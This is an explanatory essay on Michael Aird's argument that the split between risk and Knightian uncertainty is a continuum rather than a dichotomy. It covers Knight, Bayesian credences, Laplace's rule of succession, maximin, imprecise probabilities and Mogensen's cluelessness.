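# Michael Aird's "Risk and uncertainty: A false dichotomy?" and the debate over Knightian uncertainty

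## The distinction between risk and uncertainty, and how Aird came to question it

In economics and decision theory, "risk" and "uncertainty" are technical terms for two ways of not knowing what will happen. Under risk, people do not know the outcome but do know how probable each possible outcome is. Under uncertainty, often called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, they do not know the probabilities either, or there are none to know. Rolling a die is a standard example of risk, because the chance of a six is known to be one in six. Whether a new virus will kill a million people counts as uncertainty, because the virus has no track record and the probability cannot be calculated from first principles. Many writers argue that where probabilities are missing, it is impossible or inappropriate to base decisions on them.

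In *Risk and uncertainty* (2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Michael Aird argued that there is no sharp line between the two. He held that people essentially always have some basis for a probability, however flimsy, and that the die and the virus differ in how good that basis is. The dispute matters beyond economics because some of the events whose probability people most want to estimate have never happened. One is an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Aird later collected estimates of its probability in a database.

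People use the words "risk" and "uncertainty" in different ways. In ordinary speech a risk is a chance of something bad, but in the technical sense a raffle with known odds is a risk even if the worst result is winning nothing. Specialists' usage also varies. Aird quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same two words for a completely different distinction, and that a famous microeconomics textbook covers decisions based on probabilities under the heading "Choice under Uncertainty".

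### Knight's classification

Knight (1921) came to probability while trying to explain profit in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. In a perfectly competitive market, prices fall to the level of costs, leaving no profit. Yet real businesses do make profits, which some economists had explained as a reward for bearing risk. Knight disagreed, because a business can turn a measurable risk into an ordinary cost. In his example, some champagne bottles always burst, but a producer who knows what proportion will burst adds the loss to the price, just as he does with wages. A firm too small for its losses to average out can pool them with other firms through insurance. Knight therefore concluded that profit must come from something that nobody can measure and insure against.

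Knight sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them. He called those that come from calculation *a priori* probabilities. If a die is known to be perfect, anyone can work out that each face has one chance in six, and Knight thought it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. Such cases almost never arise in business.

Statistical probabilities come from counting past cases. Nobody can deduce what share of a city's buildings will burn down next year, but an insurer can estimate it from records of past fires. Buildings are less alike than throws of a die, so the insurer keeps dividing them into narrower classes and adjusts the estimate for each building's peculiarities.

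Knight's remaining category is the estimate, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge his factory. He considers what he can measure, but the decision is so nearly unique that there are not enough similar cases to count. He still forms an opinion, and he also judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that the manufacturer's action depends on both.

*A priori* and statistical probabilities count as risk, while estimates count as uncertainty. Runde (2021) notes in *Probability, risk and uncertainty* that Knight allowed that people sometimes express estimates as fractions too. Knight did not think the fraction made them measurable. He wrote that it was "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of the objective probability that a judgement is correct.

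The scheme has a flaw even in its treatment of *a priori* probability. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, reports an objection Runde made in 1998. Throws of a weighted die are as similar to one another as throws of a fair die, but the weighted die's probabilities can't be calculated, so someone has to throw it and count the results. An *a priori* probability therefore requires equally likely outcomes as well as similar instances, which Knight had not made clear.

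In his opening chapter, Knight called risk and uncertainty "radically distinct". Six chapters later he wrote that the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities is "a matter of degree only", with every gradation between a uniform group of fire hazards and a wholly unique judgement. He added that the extremes probably never occur, because there is always some basis for comparison. Gerrard therefore reads the classification as a continuum of evidence. The passages are easier to reconcile given that Knight was trying to explain profit. He took the difference in economic effect to be categorical, because firms can pool away some hazards but not others. For a person who faces a single case and has nothing to pool it with, Knight saw "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. This large concession makes him an awkward authority for anyone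 who wants separate rules for risk and uncertainty in one-off decisions.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. For the war and the copper price, he wrote, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had weighed each prospective advantage by its probability.

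Later students learned a simpler version of the distinction from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). One of the two later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the book was cited so often because it had been the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades. According to Roser, whom Aird quotes, Luce and Raiffa used "risk" for cases where probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for cases where they are completely unknown or not even meaningful. This definition omits Knight's gradations, and it is much closer to what Aird set out to attack than anything in Knight's seventh chapter.

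### Two interpretations of probability

Whether the textbook definition makes sense depends a good deal on what a probability is. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases, as a share of those cases. If a die has a one-in-six chance of showing six, then about a sixth of the throws in a very long series will be sixes.

On this reading, the distinction between risk and uncertainty is almost unavoidable. Throws of a die and house fires each form a series, but a new virus arrives only once. It could be grouped with all earlier viruses, only with its nearest relatives, or only with those that appeared in an age of air travel, and each grouping might give a different frequency. If no grouping is clearly right, there is no frequency to settle the probability, and it seems honest to say that the probability is unknown or does not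 exist.

In the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. People revise their credences as evidence comes in. *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of flipping a coin and pressing it to your arm without looking. The coin is already showing heads or tails, but your credence in heads is 0.5. A friend who glimpsed it, but not well enough to be sure, might reasonably say 0.6. The two numbers differ because you and your friend have different information.

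Runde describes how this idea entered economics through Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and, in 1954, Leonard Savage. They measured the strength of a person's belief by the odds at which that person would bet. Since people can bet on almost anything, one can always treat a rational decision-maker as having a definite probability in mind, whether or not any frequencies exist.

Bayesians with almost no evidence may start from an uninformative prior, a probability distribution meant to express near-total ignorance. Knight himself gave an example in which one man knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. The second man's probability of drawing red is 75 per cent. Knight admitted that the first man would have to bet as though the chances were even.

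Suppose a player throws a die with an unknown bias and regards every possible chance of rolling at least a four, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The average of those chances is 1/2, so that is the player's credence for the first throw. If *s* of the first *n* throws come up four or higher, the credence for the next throw becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula called Laplace's rule of succession. Eight successes in ten throws raise it to 9/12, or 75 per cent. A player with strong reasons to think the die fair would also start at 1/2, but with more evidence behind that credence, so ten throws would barely change it. Aird calls a probability with a lot of good evidence behind it "well-grounded", "trustworthy" or "resilient".

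The choice of interpretation also affects what people can calculate. The expected value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 30 euros if a fair die lands on four or higher, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 15 euros. If the die has an unknown bias, someone who wants a known frequency has no probability to multiply the 30 euros by. The Bayesian player from the last paragraph still multiplies by 1/2 and gets 15 euros.

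If a probability is a credence, the distinction starts to look suspect, because it makes little sense to say that the probability exists in the world but is unknown. A person can lack evidence, but that is a matter of degree. Many economists came to think the distinction redundant, and according to Runde, much of mainstream economics paid it little attention from the 1960s onwards. Roser's examples, cited by Aird, include economists who dismissed it as "sterile".

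Knight anticipated a version of this argument and was not persuaded. He wrote that with a fair coin, people know positively that there is no reason to expect heads over tails, rather than merely lacking one, and he thought they could make the probability judgement with confidence only on that condition. He therefore saw an even chance based on such knowledge as different from one based on ignorance. A Bayesian can reply that the difference is real and shows up in how each credence responds to new evidence, as it does with the two dice players. Much of the later dispute is about whether that reply captures everything Knight had in mind.

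### How the post came about

Aird came to question the distinction after a reader commented on his writing about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about moral claims, such as whether the wellbeing of future generations matters. The reader asked what he meant by "uncertainty", explaining that he himself reserved "risk" for settings where one can reasonably assign probabilities to the outcomes. Aird replied that he had been using "uncertainty" to cover risk as well, without thinking about it explicitly, and that he was somewhat confused about the distinction. He thought it pointed at something real but was too binary. He later told the reader that the comment had led to two posts, one on whether the distinction makes sense and one on whether it is useful in practice.

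Before either of them, on 17 January 2020, he published *Can we always assign, and make sense of, subjective probabilities?*, which grew out of an example from a writer named Chris Smith. An atheist called Kyle puts the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 2 per cent. Smith did not know what to make of the number, since Kyle has not observed a batch of realities and counted how many contained gods, and could hardly explain why he said 2 per cent and not 4. Smith suspected that other atheists would give anything from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent, and he called such figures "hazy probabilities". Aird's tentative answer was that people can assign meaningful probabilities even here, though many should hold theirs with far less confidence. When a commenter remarked that this might be the old debate between frequentists and subjectivists, Aird replied that he had meant to start from the Bayesian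 side but had failed to make that clear, probably because he wrote the post quickly and LessWrong leans Bayesian.

*Risk and uncertainty* followed on 18 January. In it, Aird said he was not an expert and was collecting and analysing existing ideas, not offering anything brand new. He referred readers to a short post by Ozzie Gooen, a series by Nate Soares, and Roser's paper, "The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction". According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Roser argues that we almost always have probabilities of some kind for making policy, and that we should use poorly supported ones if they are the best available. Aird wanted to clarify his own thinking, give newcomers an accessible primer, and prepare for a post that would ask the same questions about moral uncertainty.

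*Risk and uncertainty* makes four claims:

1. People who use the distinction usually fail to specify it properly, and lean on ambiguous words such as "known" or "exact".
2. They usually discuss it as absolute and binary, as if in some cases we really do know the probabilities and in others we cannot know them at all.
3. That dichotomy is false. We sometimes have an extremely good basis for a probability and sometimes hardly any, with a continuum in between.
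4. Believing in the dichotomy can lead people to adopt strange and suboptimal ways of making decisions.

In a footnote, Aird narrowed the claims he was disputing. Some people who discuss the distinction may mean only that people perceive one, which would make it worth studying for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. Aird thought this pretty likely and set it aside. He questioned whether people *should* draw the distinction and whether it exists in the world. Experiments showing that people treat known and unknown odds differently therefore do not refute him on their own.

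He also put off the question of whether acting *as if* the distinction were real might be a useful rule of thumb. He answered "probably no" on 20 January, in a post on the downsides of using explicit probabilities (those that people state as numbers and use in their decisions).

This time he stated near the top that the post would "essentially presume" the Bayesian interpretation, or possibly also argue for it, though he doubted that all of his claims depended on it. The first two probably do not, since they concern how other people write. The third is harder to separate from it, because a committed frequentist could agree that evidence comes in every degree of quality and still maintain that a one-off event has no probability.

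## Aird's case that uncertainty comes in degrees

In *Risk and uncertainty*, Aird took the textbook definition at its word and denied that any probability is either perfectly known or completely unknown. His argument has three premises:

1. A sharp line would require some probabilities that we can know with absolute certainty, or some about which we can know absolutely nothing, or both.
2. We can't know any probability with absolute certainty, because we should never be absolutely certain of anything.
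3. There is no probability about which we can know nothing, because we essentially always have some basis for an estimate, however flimsy. Failing that, we can use some type of uninformative prior.

Aird was less confident in the third premise than in the others, and less sure how to phrase it. He said he could not prove any of them. Instead he tried to show that the examples other writers use to illustrate the distinction fail to do so. He argued that this failure is fairly strong evidence for the second and third premises until someone produces a better example. He called himself "fairly confident" that all three premises, or statements sufficiently like them, are true.

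Aird gives no examples for the first premise, although a lot depends on it. The premise holds if "known" and "completely unknown" mean what they seem to mean, but not for someone who draws the line elsewhere, for instance between evidence that supports a single number and evidence that supports only a range (an imprecise credence).

Aird also thought the words themselves caused trouble, drawing on Ozzie Gooen, who had noticed that every Merriam-Webster definition of "risk" concerns something bad. There is also a science called "uncertainty quantification", which should be impossible under the technical definition of uncertainty, but none called "risk quantification".

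### The die and the virus

Aird argued that he couldn't be certain of the probability of rolling a six, even though a die is supposed to be the clearest case of a known probability. The die may have worn down slightly so that six comes up more often, someone may have swapped it at the last minute, or the thrower may have learned to control it. Aird would still happily bet at odds of one in six. He also denied that he could be certain of the chance that cancer screening gives a wrong diagnosis, since the studies behind the estimate may contain errors or define cancer in a way that doesn't quite fit the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty.

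The die example is a little tricky for a Bayesian. If you suspect that the die is worn but have no idea which face this favours, your credence in a six should still be exactly one in six. You are unsure how often the die would show a six in a long series of throws, and so how far your credence would move if you watched it for an afternoon. That doubt is enough for Aird's purpose. But few people who call a die throw a risk claim absolute certainty about the odds, so the example does little to challenge them, and the third premise is the one worth arguing over.

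Aird supported that premise with the example of the new virus, asking readers to compare two predictions about how many people it will kill. One is between 0 and 1 million. The other is between 1 trillion and 1 trillion plus 1 million, which is more people than exist. Everyone would call the first more likely, so everyone knows something about the probability. The two ranges are equally wide, so a prior spread evenly over all numbers would rate them equally likely. The judgement must therefore come from knowledge about earlier viruses and the size of the world's population. Aird added that, according to Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, some people reliably do better than chance at predicting political events that others call unique.

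*Can we always assign, and make sense of, subjective probabilities?* makes a similar argument about when someone will build artificial general intelligence. Few people would think it as likely to arrive in some millennium 50 quintillion years from now as in this one. Aird considers the objection that this may show only that some probabilities would be outrageous, not that we can or should assign one. He replies that if some probabilities are more reasonable than others, using those is better than using an uninformative prior. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because we can know that a virus won't kill a trillion people without knowing whether the chance of more than a million deaths is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

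### How evidence accumulates

Between the die and the virus there is room for any amount of evidence, and coins make this easy to see. One coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Nobody has ever tossed the other. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely (a uniform prior) has a credence of 1/2 in heads on the next toss of either coin. Then each coin lands heads three times running. By Laplace's rule of succession, the credence for the well-tested coin becomes 504/1005, or about 0.50, while the credence for the new one jumps to 4/5. Coins with some history fall in between:

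| Earlier tosses | Earlier heads | Credence in heads | After three more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Risk doesn't begin at any particular row. The coins also have different odds for bets on more than one toss, even before anyone tosses them again. The chance of three heads in a row is about 1/8 for the well-tested coin but 1/4 for the new one, because the new one might be heavily biased towards heads. A Bayesian can therefore treat the two coins differently without using two kinds of probability.

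Aird used the same formula in the companion post to answer Chris Smith's puzzle about Kyle, the atheist who gives an all-powerful god a 2 per cent chance. He proposed listing earlier claims that resemble the one in question, such as other religious claims, and counting how many turned out to be true. Suppose there were 18 and all turned out false. The raw proportion would make it certain that the new claim is false too, which Aird thought too confident. Laplace's rule gives a 19/20 chance that it is false, leaving a 5 per cent chance that it is true. One would then adjust for how well the claim fits with physics, how simple it is, and whether psychology can explain why people would believe it even if it were false.

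This gives Kyle's number a meaning, but it does less to settle what the number should be. Under the same rule, 2 per cent corresponds to 48 claims, all of them false, and the 0.001 per cent that Smith imagined another atheist giving corresponds to nearly 100,000. Someone who counts each religion as one claim and someone who counts each reported miracle will get probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, and the formula does not determine which way of counting is right.

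Aird presented all this as tentative. He had never gone through the procedure himself and doubted that many people had. He thought it more realistic that people consult a feeling and turn it into a number by asking which bets they would accept. Training can improve such numbers in some fields, but he knew of no evidence that it does so for supernatural claims. Claims that could never affect anything observable were harder still, because nobody finds out whether any of them is true and there is nothing to count. He thought simplicity might still be some guide, but was "very unsure".

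### Unknown unknowns

Each case so far has involved a definite claim that somebody had in mind. But Holden Karnofsky, whom Aird quotes, described uncertainty as including "missing pieces of one's model", meaning possibilities that nobody has thought of. Some writers call these unknown unknowns, or black swans if they would also have large effects. Aird was less confident here than anywhere else in the post, and he relied mainly on Nate Soares.

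Soares gives the example of whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease 70 years from now. He can't list the surprises that might come before then, but he can ask whether they would, on average, make a cure easier or harder, and raise or lower his credence accordingly. If he has no idea, he leaves his credence at, say, 50 per cent, even though he expects it to be very different in 35 years. This is consistent Bayesian reasoning as long as he can't predict the direction of the change.

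Sometimes the outcome a person needs to predict is one they haven't thought of. In such cases, Soares recommends putting a high credence on "something I haven't thought of" and placing a high value on new ideas and information. He thinks the problem arises because reasoners can't consider every hypothesis, and he sees no need for a separate kind of uncertainty.

Aird found this "fairly sound", but later work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to him that Soares's advice might not be enough. That work concerned agents that are part of the world they are trying to model and too small to hold a model of all of it. He thought this would be a separate problem. It would show that people can't assign a probability to something they have never thought of, but not that any claim can't be given a probability once someone considers it.

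Other writers draw the boundary in much the same place. *Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial built around a model of liability insurance, finds that Bayesian methods can handle Knightian uncertainty and fail only where the sample space, the list of what could happen, is in question. *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* similarly criticizes economists for mostly discussing possibilities that people have imagined and could in principle judge probable or improbable, and neglecting those that nobody has imagined.

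Aird therefore concedes more with this reservation than he implies. A Bayesian updates a hypothesis by asking how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Nobody can estimate that likelihood for "something I haven't thought of", so even if one gives it a credence of 20 per cent, there is no clear way to revise that figure as evidence comes in. The third premise still holds because it concerns claims that someone has put into words, but many of the worries called Knightian uncertainty are about possibilities that nobody has put into words.

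### Choosing without probabilities

Aird's fourth claim is about strange ways of making decisions. Here he drew on Dominic Roser, who examined three rules for choosing when there are no probabilities.

The principle of indifference is to treat all possible outcomes as equally likely. In 2001, two climate scientists writing in *Science* gave various emissions scenarios equal probability because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had declined to assign probabilities. Roser objects that there is often no natural way to divide up the outcomes. If the two possible outcomes are that a virus kills more than a million people or that it doesn't, each gets a probability of 1/2. If someone then splits the second outcome into fewer than a thousand deaths and a thousand to a million deaths, the probability of more than a million falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the virus.

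Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Roser argued that, taken literally, it gives no way to choose between climate policies, because human extinction is a possible outcome of all of them. Its defenders therefore speak of the worst "realistic" or "plausible" outcome. But calling an outcome realistic means judging that it is not highly improbable, so the rule still needs probabilities. Roser thought it arbitrary to ignore probabilities after using them to decide which outcomes count.

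Maximin has more careful defenders than this suggests. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version, which applies only if there is a plausible threat of serious harm, decision-makers lack reliable information about probabilities, and they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures. Roser's point still applies to the word "plausible". But Gardiner could answer that people can judge a threat likely enough to meet some low threshold without being able to compare its probability with anything else, and the virus example leaves room for that answer. People can also doubt maximin without sharing Aird's view of probability. Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), holds that Knightian uncertainty is real and still sees serious problems with the rule.

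Aird also cited Soares against maximin, though he wasn't certain that Soares was attacking the same rule. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares rejects a different rule, which is to maximise *minimum expected* utility. Someone following this rule works out each option's average result under every set of probabilities that might be right, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. Soares illustrates it with a game. A player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. In the first box, drawer A has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of winning $99,300, an average gain of $3, while drawer B holds $2. In the second box, drawer A is a similar gamble worth $5 on average and drawer B holds $10.

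The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the rule picks drawer A and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. Plain maximin would pick drawer B because of the possible loss. So would a Bayesian who thought the boxes equally likely, since the averages would then be $4 for drawer A and $6 for drawer B. Soares's game is a good objection to a rule that is supposed to be cautious, but it doesn't count against plain maximin. His other argument does, because the true worst case of almost any choice is something like the laws of physics turning out to be a cruel trick, and nobody can plan around that.

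Roser's remaining rule is to avoid options that lack probabilities. He tested it with two choices between urns:

- In scenario A, you can draw a lottery ticket from an urn in which 50 per cent of the tickets win, or from one with an unknown proportion of winners.
- In scenario B, the proportion in the second urn is still unknown, but only 1 per cent of the tickets in the first urn win.

The rule favours the first urn in both scenarios. Many people would agree in scenario A but hesitate in scenario B. Roser thought it hopeless to justify either intuition. Aird also cited a warning from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that if we attend only to risks that suit rigorous methods, we would ignore many of the largest ones.

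The preference in scenario A is common. According to *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019), Daniel Ellsberg observed that people tend to bet on an urn with known contents over one with unknown contents, whichever colour wins. No single set of credences can justify this when the known urn is half red and half black. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies a credence below 1/2 that the other urn will yield red, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black, but the two credences must add up to 1. It is disputed whether this counts against the preference or against single credences. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that such an aversion to unknown odds is desirable.

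Roser's list omits a rule discussed in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for cases where evidence is very sparse. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with the weight reflecting how optimistic the chooser is. Like maximin, it requires someone to decide which outcomes are possible enough to count, but for the best outcome as well as the worst.

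Roser wrote that throwing away poorly supported probabilities would be like a pilot with bad eyesight closing her eyes. But one can give up the sharp distinction between risk and uncertainty and still be quite cautious. Roser did not conclude that we should simply maximise expected value. He rejected expected utility theory where it leaves no proper room for rights, and according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* he thought we should follow precautionary intuitions even when we have probabilities.

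Baron (2017), like Aird, started from the Bayesian interpretation of probability. In *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, he reached a similar conclusion to Aird's, that the difference between risk and ambiguity is a matter of perception and that decision theory does not need it.

### The trouble with uninformative priors

Scenario B reveals a tension between Aird and Roser, the source he relied on most. With a uniform prior over the proportion of winning tickets, the unknown urn offers a 1/2 chance of winning, so anyone should prefer it to a 1 per cent chance. Roser suspected that our instinct to prefer it rests on "an unjustified application of the Principle of Indifference". But Aird's third premise relies on uninformative priors as a last resort, and a uniform prior applies that same principle to a continuous quantity.

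Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. Suppose you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre. The probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if every side length is equally likely, 1/4 if every face area is, and 1/8 if every volume is, because a cube with half-metre sides has a face area of 1/4 square metre and a volume of 1/8 cubic metre. Each prior is meant to express the same ignorance. Learning that the machine cuts lengths at random would settle which one to use, but then you would no longer be ignorant.

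Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?*, objected to indifference principles in general on related grounds. He thought that uncertainty is our default state and that being entitled to treat something as a risk is "a cognitive achievement", which these principles make trivial. Aird's continuum leaves room for achievement, since a credence based on a thousand tosses is far more stable than one based on none. But Weatherson objects to assigning the untossed coin a credence of 1/2 without any evidence.

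This hardly weakens the third premise where there is plenty of evidence. Statisticians have another standard uninformative prior for a coin's bias, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to extreme biases. It changes Laplace's formula to (*s* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1). For the coin with 1,000 earlier tosses, the two formulas agree to five decimal places after the three extra heads. For the coin with no history, Laplace's formula gives 0.80 and the Jeffreys version gives 0.875. For a claim like Kyle's, where all 18 precedents were false, the chance of truth is 5 per cent with Laplace's formula and 2.6 per cent with the Jeffreys version.

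The premise's main support, that we nearly always have some relevant evidence, therefore still holds, and it covers the viruses and wars that people usually offer as examples of Knightian uncertainty. The fallback, an uninformative prior, is weaker. It always produces a number, so in that sense Aird is right that one is available. But when the evidence is thin, that number depends heavily on the choice of prior, and the evidence falls far short of justifying one particular probability.

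## The case for a difference in kind

Several commenters on *Risk and uncertainty* thought Aird had missed a real difference. None of them claimed that anyone is ever completely ignorant of a probability, so Aird could not answer them just by repeating his premises.

### Repetition

One commenter argued that risk and uncertainty differ in how people can manage them. A casino with a 3 per cent edge cannot predict any single bet, but over a year it can be fairly sure of keeping about 3 per cent of the money staked. A gambler with the same edge might go broke before the averages worked in his favour. The commenter called the gambler's situation uncertainty, even though the odds are the same.

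Aird first replied that a casino can't be absolutely certain of its edge either, and that repetition is just another source of evidence about the odds. The commenter answered that the odds were known in the example, and that repetition mattered because it lets results average out. Suppose a fair coin pays $60 on heads and costs $50 on tails. Would people feel the same about tossing it once as about tossing it as often as they liked?

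Each toss gains $5 on average, but a single toss has an even chance of losing money. The chance of being behind falls to about 18 per cent after 100 tosses and about 0.2 per cent after 1,000.

Aird explained the difference by the diminishing value of money. Someone with only $150 could lose a third of it on one toss, and the chance of winning $60 may not make up for that. Logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, supports this explanation. The toss leaves this person with either $210 or $100, and that prospect is only as good as having $145 for certain. So although the bet gains $5 on average, taking it is as bad for this person as losing $5. On the same assumption, anyone with more than $300 should take the bet.

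That threshold is low, and many people with far more than $300 might still refuse a single toss. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists im taking the economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, calls it "just wrong" to equate risk aversion with a declining utility function for money. Aird could accept this, since he was discussing what people should do, not what they do.

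His reply works for that purpose. Repetition matters, but a single toss of a fair coin is as clear a case of risk as any, and the number of tosses is a matter of degree. The commenter's view is close to that of Knight, who cared about which hazards a firm can pool, but pooling has nothing to do with how well anyone knows the odds.

### Insurance

Another commenter proposed that a gamble involves risk when its expected value is defined and finite, and uncertainty when it isn't. Under uncertainty, a person can still decide if forced to, but can't pay anyone a fair price to take over the gamble, so nobody can insure it. Aird doesn't seem to have replied.

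The St Petersburg game is a good test of this definition. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite, although every probability is known exactly. A new virus, by contrast, can't kill more people than exist, so any set of credences gives a finite expected number of deaths. The definition therefore classes the coin game as uncertainty and the virus as risk, which is the reverse of what people usually mean by those terms.

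This proposal does identify a real problem for insurers. If losses have an infinite expected value, the average loss never stabilizes, however many policies the insurer sells. The line between finite and infinite is also perfectly sharp, unlike the lines the other proposals draw. But which side of the line a gamble falls on depends on the size of its payoffs. If the bank could never pay more than about $1.07 billion (2 to the power of 30), the expected payout of the St Petersburg game would fall to $31, even though nobody would know anything more about the coin.

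The broader idea that nobody can insure against uncertainty is also open to doubt. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, calls this idea "received wisdom" in its review of Tom Baker's *Uncertainty > Risk*. Baker draws his lessons from the insurance runoff market, in which companies take over other insurers' old liabilities.

### Vague but useful words

A third commenter thought Aird was asking too much of language. Most words have vague boundaries, and "known probability" can still be useful elsewhere even if it fails at the boundary. Software engineers, for example, list what might go wrong with a project and rate each item's probability as high, medium, low or unknown. Their colleagues then challenge the ratings, and the group gradually comes to use the words the same way. The commenter thought such a scheme could be judged only by testing whether it helped planners predict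 dates and costs better than another method did.

Aird agreed with much of this and said he might write the post quite differently if he did it again. He had argued that risk and uncertainty are two ends of one dimension, so "more trustworthy" and "less trustworthy" could replace them. But he admitted that "short" and "tall" are also ends of one dimension, and people find both words useful. He was also troubled by how much his argument relied on the phrase "absolute, binary distinction". He thought the phrase was clear enough to use and far more meaningful than "Knightian uncertainty", but suspected that it was not absolutely meaningful.

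He still maintained that people who use the distinction say we have "zero" knowledge of a probability, whereas nobody calls a building "completely tall". They also recommend one method when we "have" probabilities and another when we don't, instead of a gradual shift between the two. This is a fair criticism of the textbook definition, but it doesn't apply to the software engineers, who treat "unknown" as one rating among several and don't change their decision theory when they use it.

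### Evidence that supports no single number

Philosophers have a better argument for a difference in kind. Evidence may rule out some probabilities and still give no reason to choose any one of those that remain. This argument avoids Aird's first premise because it doesn't assume that anyone knows a probability for certain or knows nothing about it.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before attacking it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to defend 54 per cent over 18 or 91, and an answer like "between 10 and 80 per cent" seems more natural. You also have hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but your credence in that should clearly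 be very close to 50 per cent.

The two cases create a difficulty for Aird's continuum because there is very little evidence in both, yet a single number seems appropriate in only one.

Defenders of imprecise credences hold that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should have no precise credence about the bag. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), wrote that people who insist on a precise credence are not "giving evidence its due". The usual model represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The encyclopedia compares this set to a committee whose members each have precise credences and update them as a Bayesian would.

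Aird could reply that this is only a complicated way of describing a poorly grounded credence. DiGiovanni (2025) rejects that view in *Should you go with your best guess?*, distinguishing suspending judgement from having wide error bars or a credence that might easily change. The difference can affect what people choose. Suppose you can have one of two tickets. One pays $1 if a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses lands heads next, and the other pays $1 if a never-tossed coin lands heads. A Bayesian with a credence of 1/2 in heads for both coins is indifferent, so adding one cent to either prize makes them prefer that ticket. Someone whose credence for the new coin runs from 0.3 to 0.7 is undecided, and remains undecided after the cent is added.

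DiGiovanni applies this to a person who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number grew to 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence for a pause, but he doubts it should lead that person to favour one.

One objection is that a range requires two arbitrary numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are arbitrary but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a point. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* takes the objection further, arguing that the plausibility of probability functions varies smoothly, with no sharp cutoff between plausible and implausible ones. This argument closely resembles Aird's against Knightian uncertainty and is just as good here.

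It doesn't get us back to a single number, however. That would require weighting the values in the range and averaging them, and DiGiovanni objects that there is often no privileged way to choose the weights. If every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 gets equal weight, the average probability is 0.50. If every value of the *odds* in that range gets equal weight instead, it is about 0.56. The same difficulty arises with the factory's cubes.

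### Cluelessness

In a footnote, Aird quoted the philosopher Mogensen, who uses this version of the distinction. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares two charities between which the choice looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it could do as much good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197.

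But saving children's lives has other effects. It might increase the population, or decrease it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which. A larger population might produce more innovation or do more damage to the environment. Any of this could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and with so many future lives at stake, even a tiny change could outweigh everything else. Mogensen doubts that this evidence warrants precise probabilities, and he describes the situation, in Knight's terms, as uncertainty rather than risk.

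He then applies the *maximality rule*, on which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. If Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under even one function, a donor who follows the rule need not prefer the bed nets. Mogensen doesn't insist that the rule is correct, and he admits he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our ignorance.

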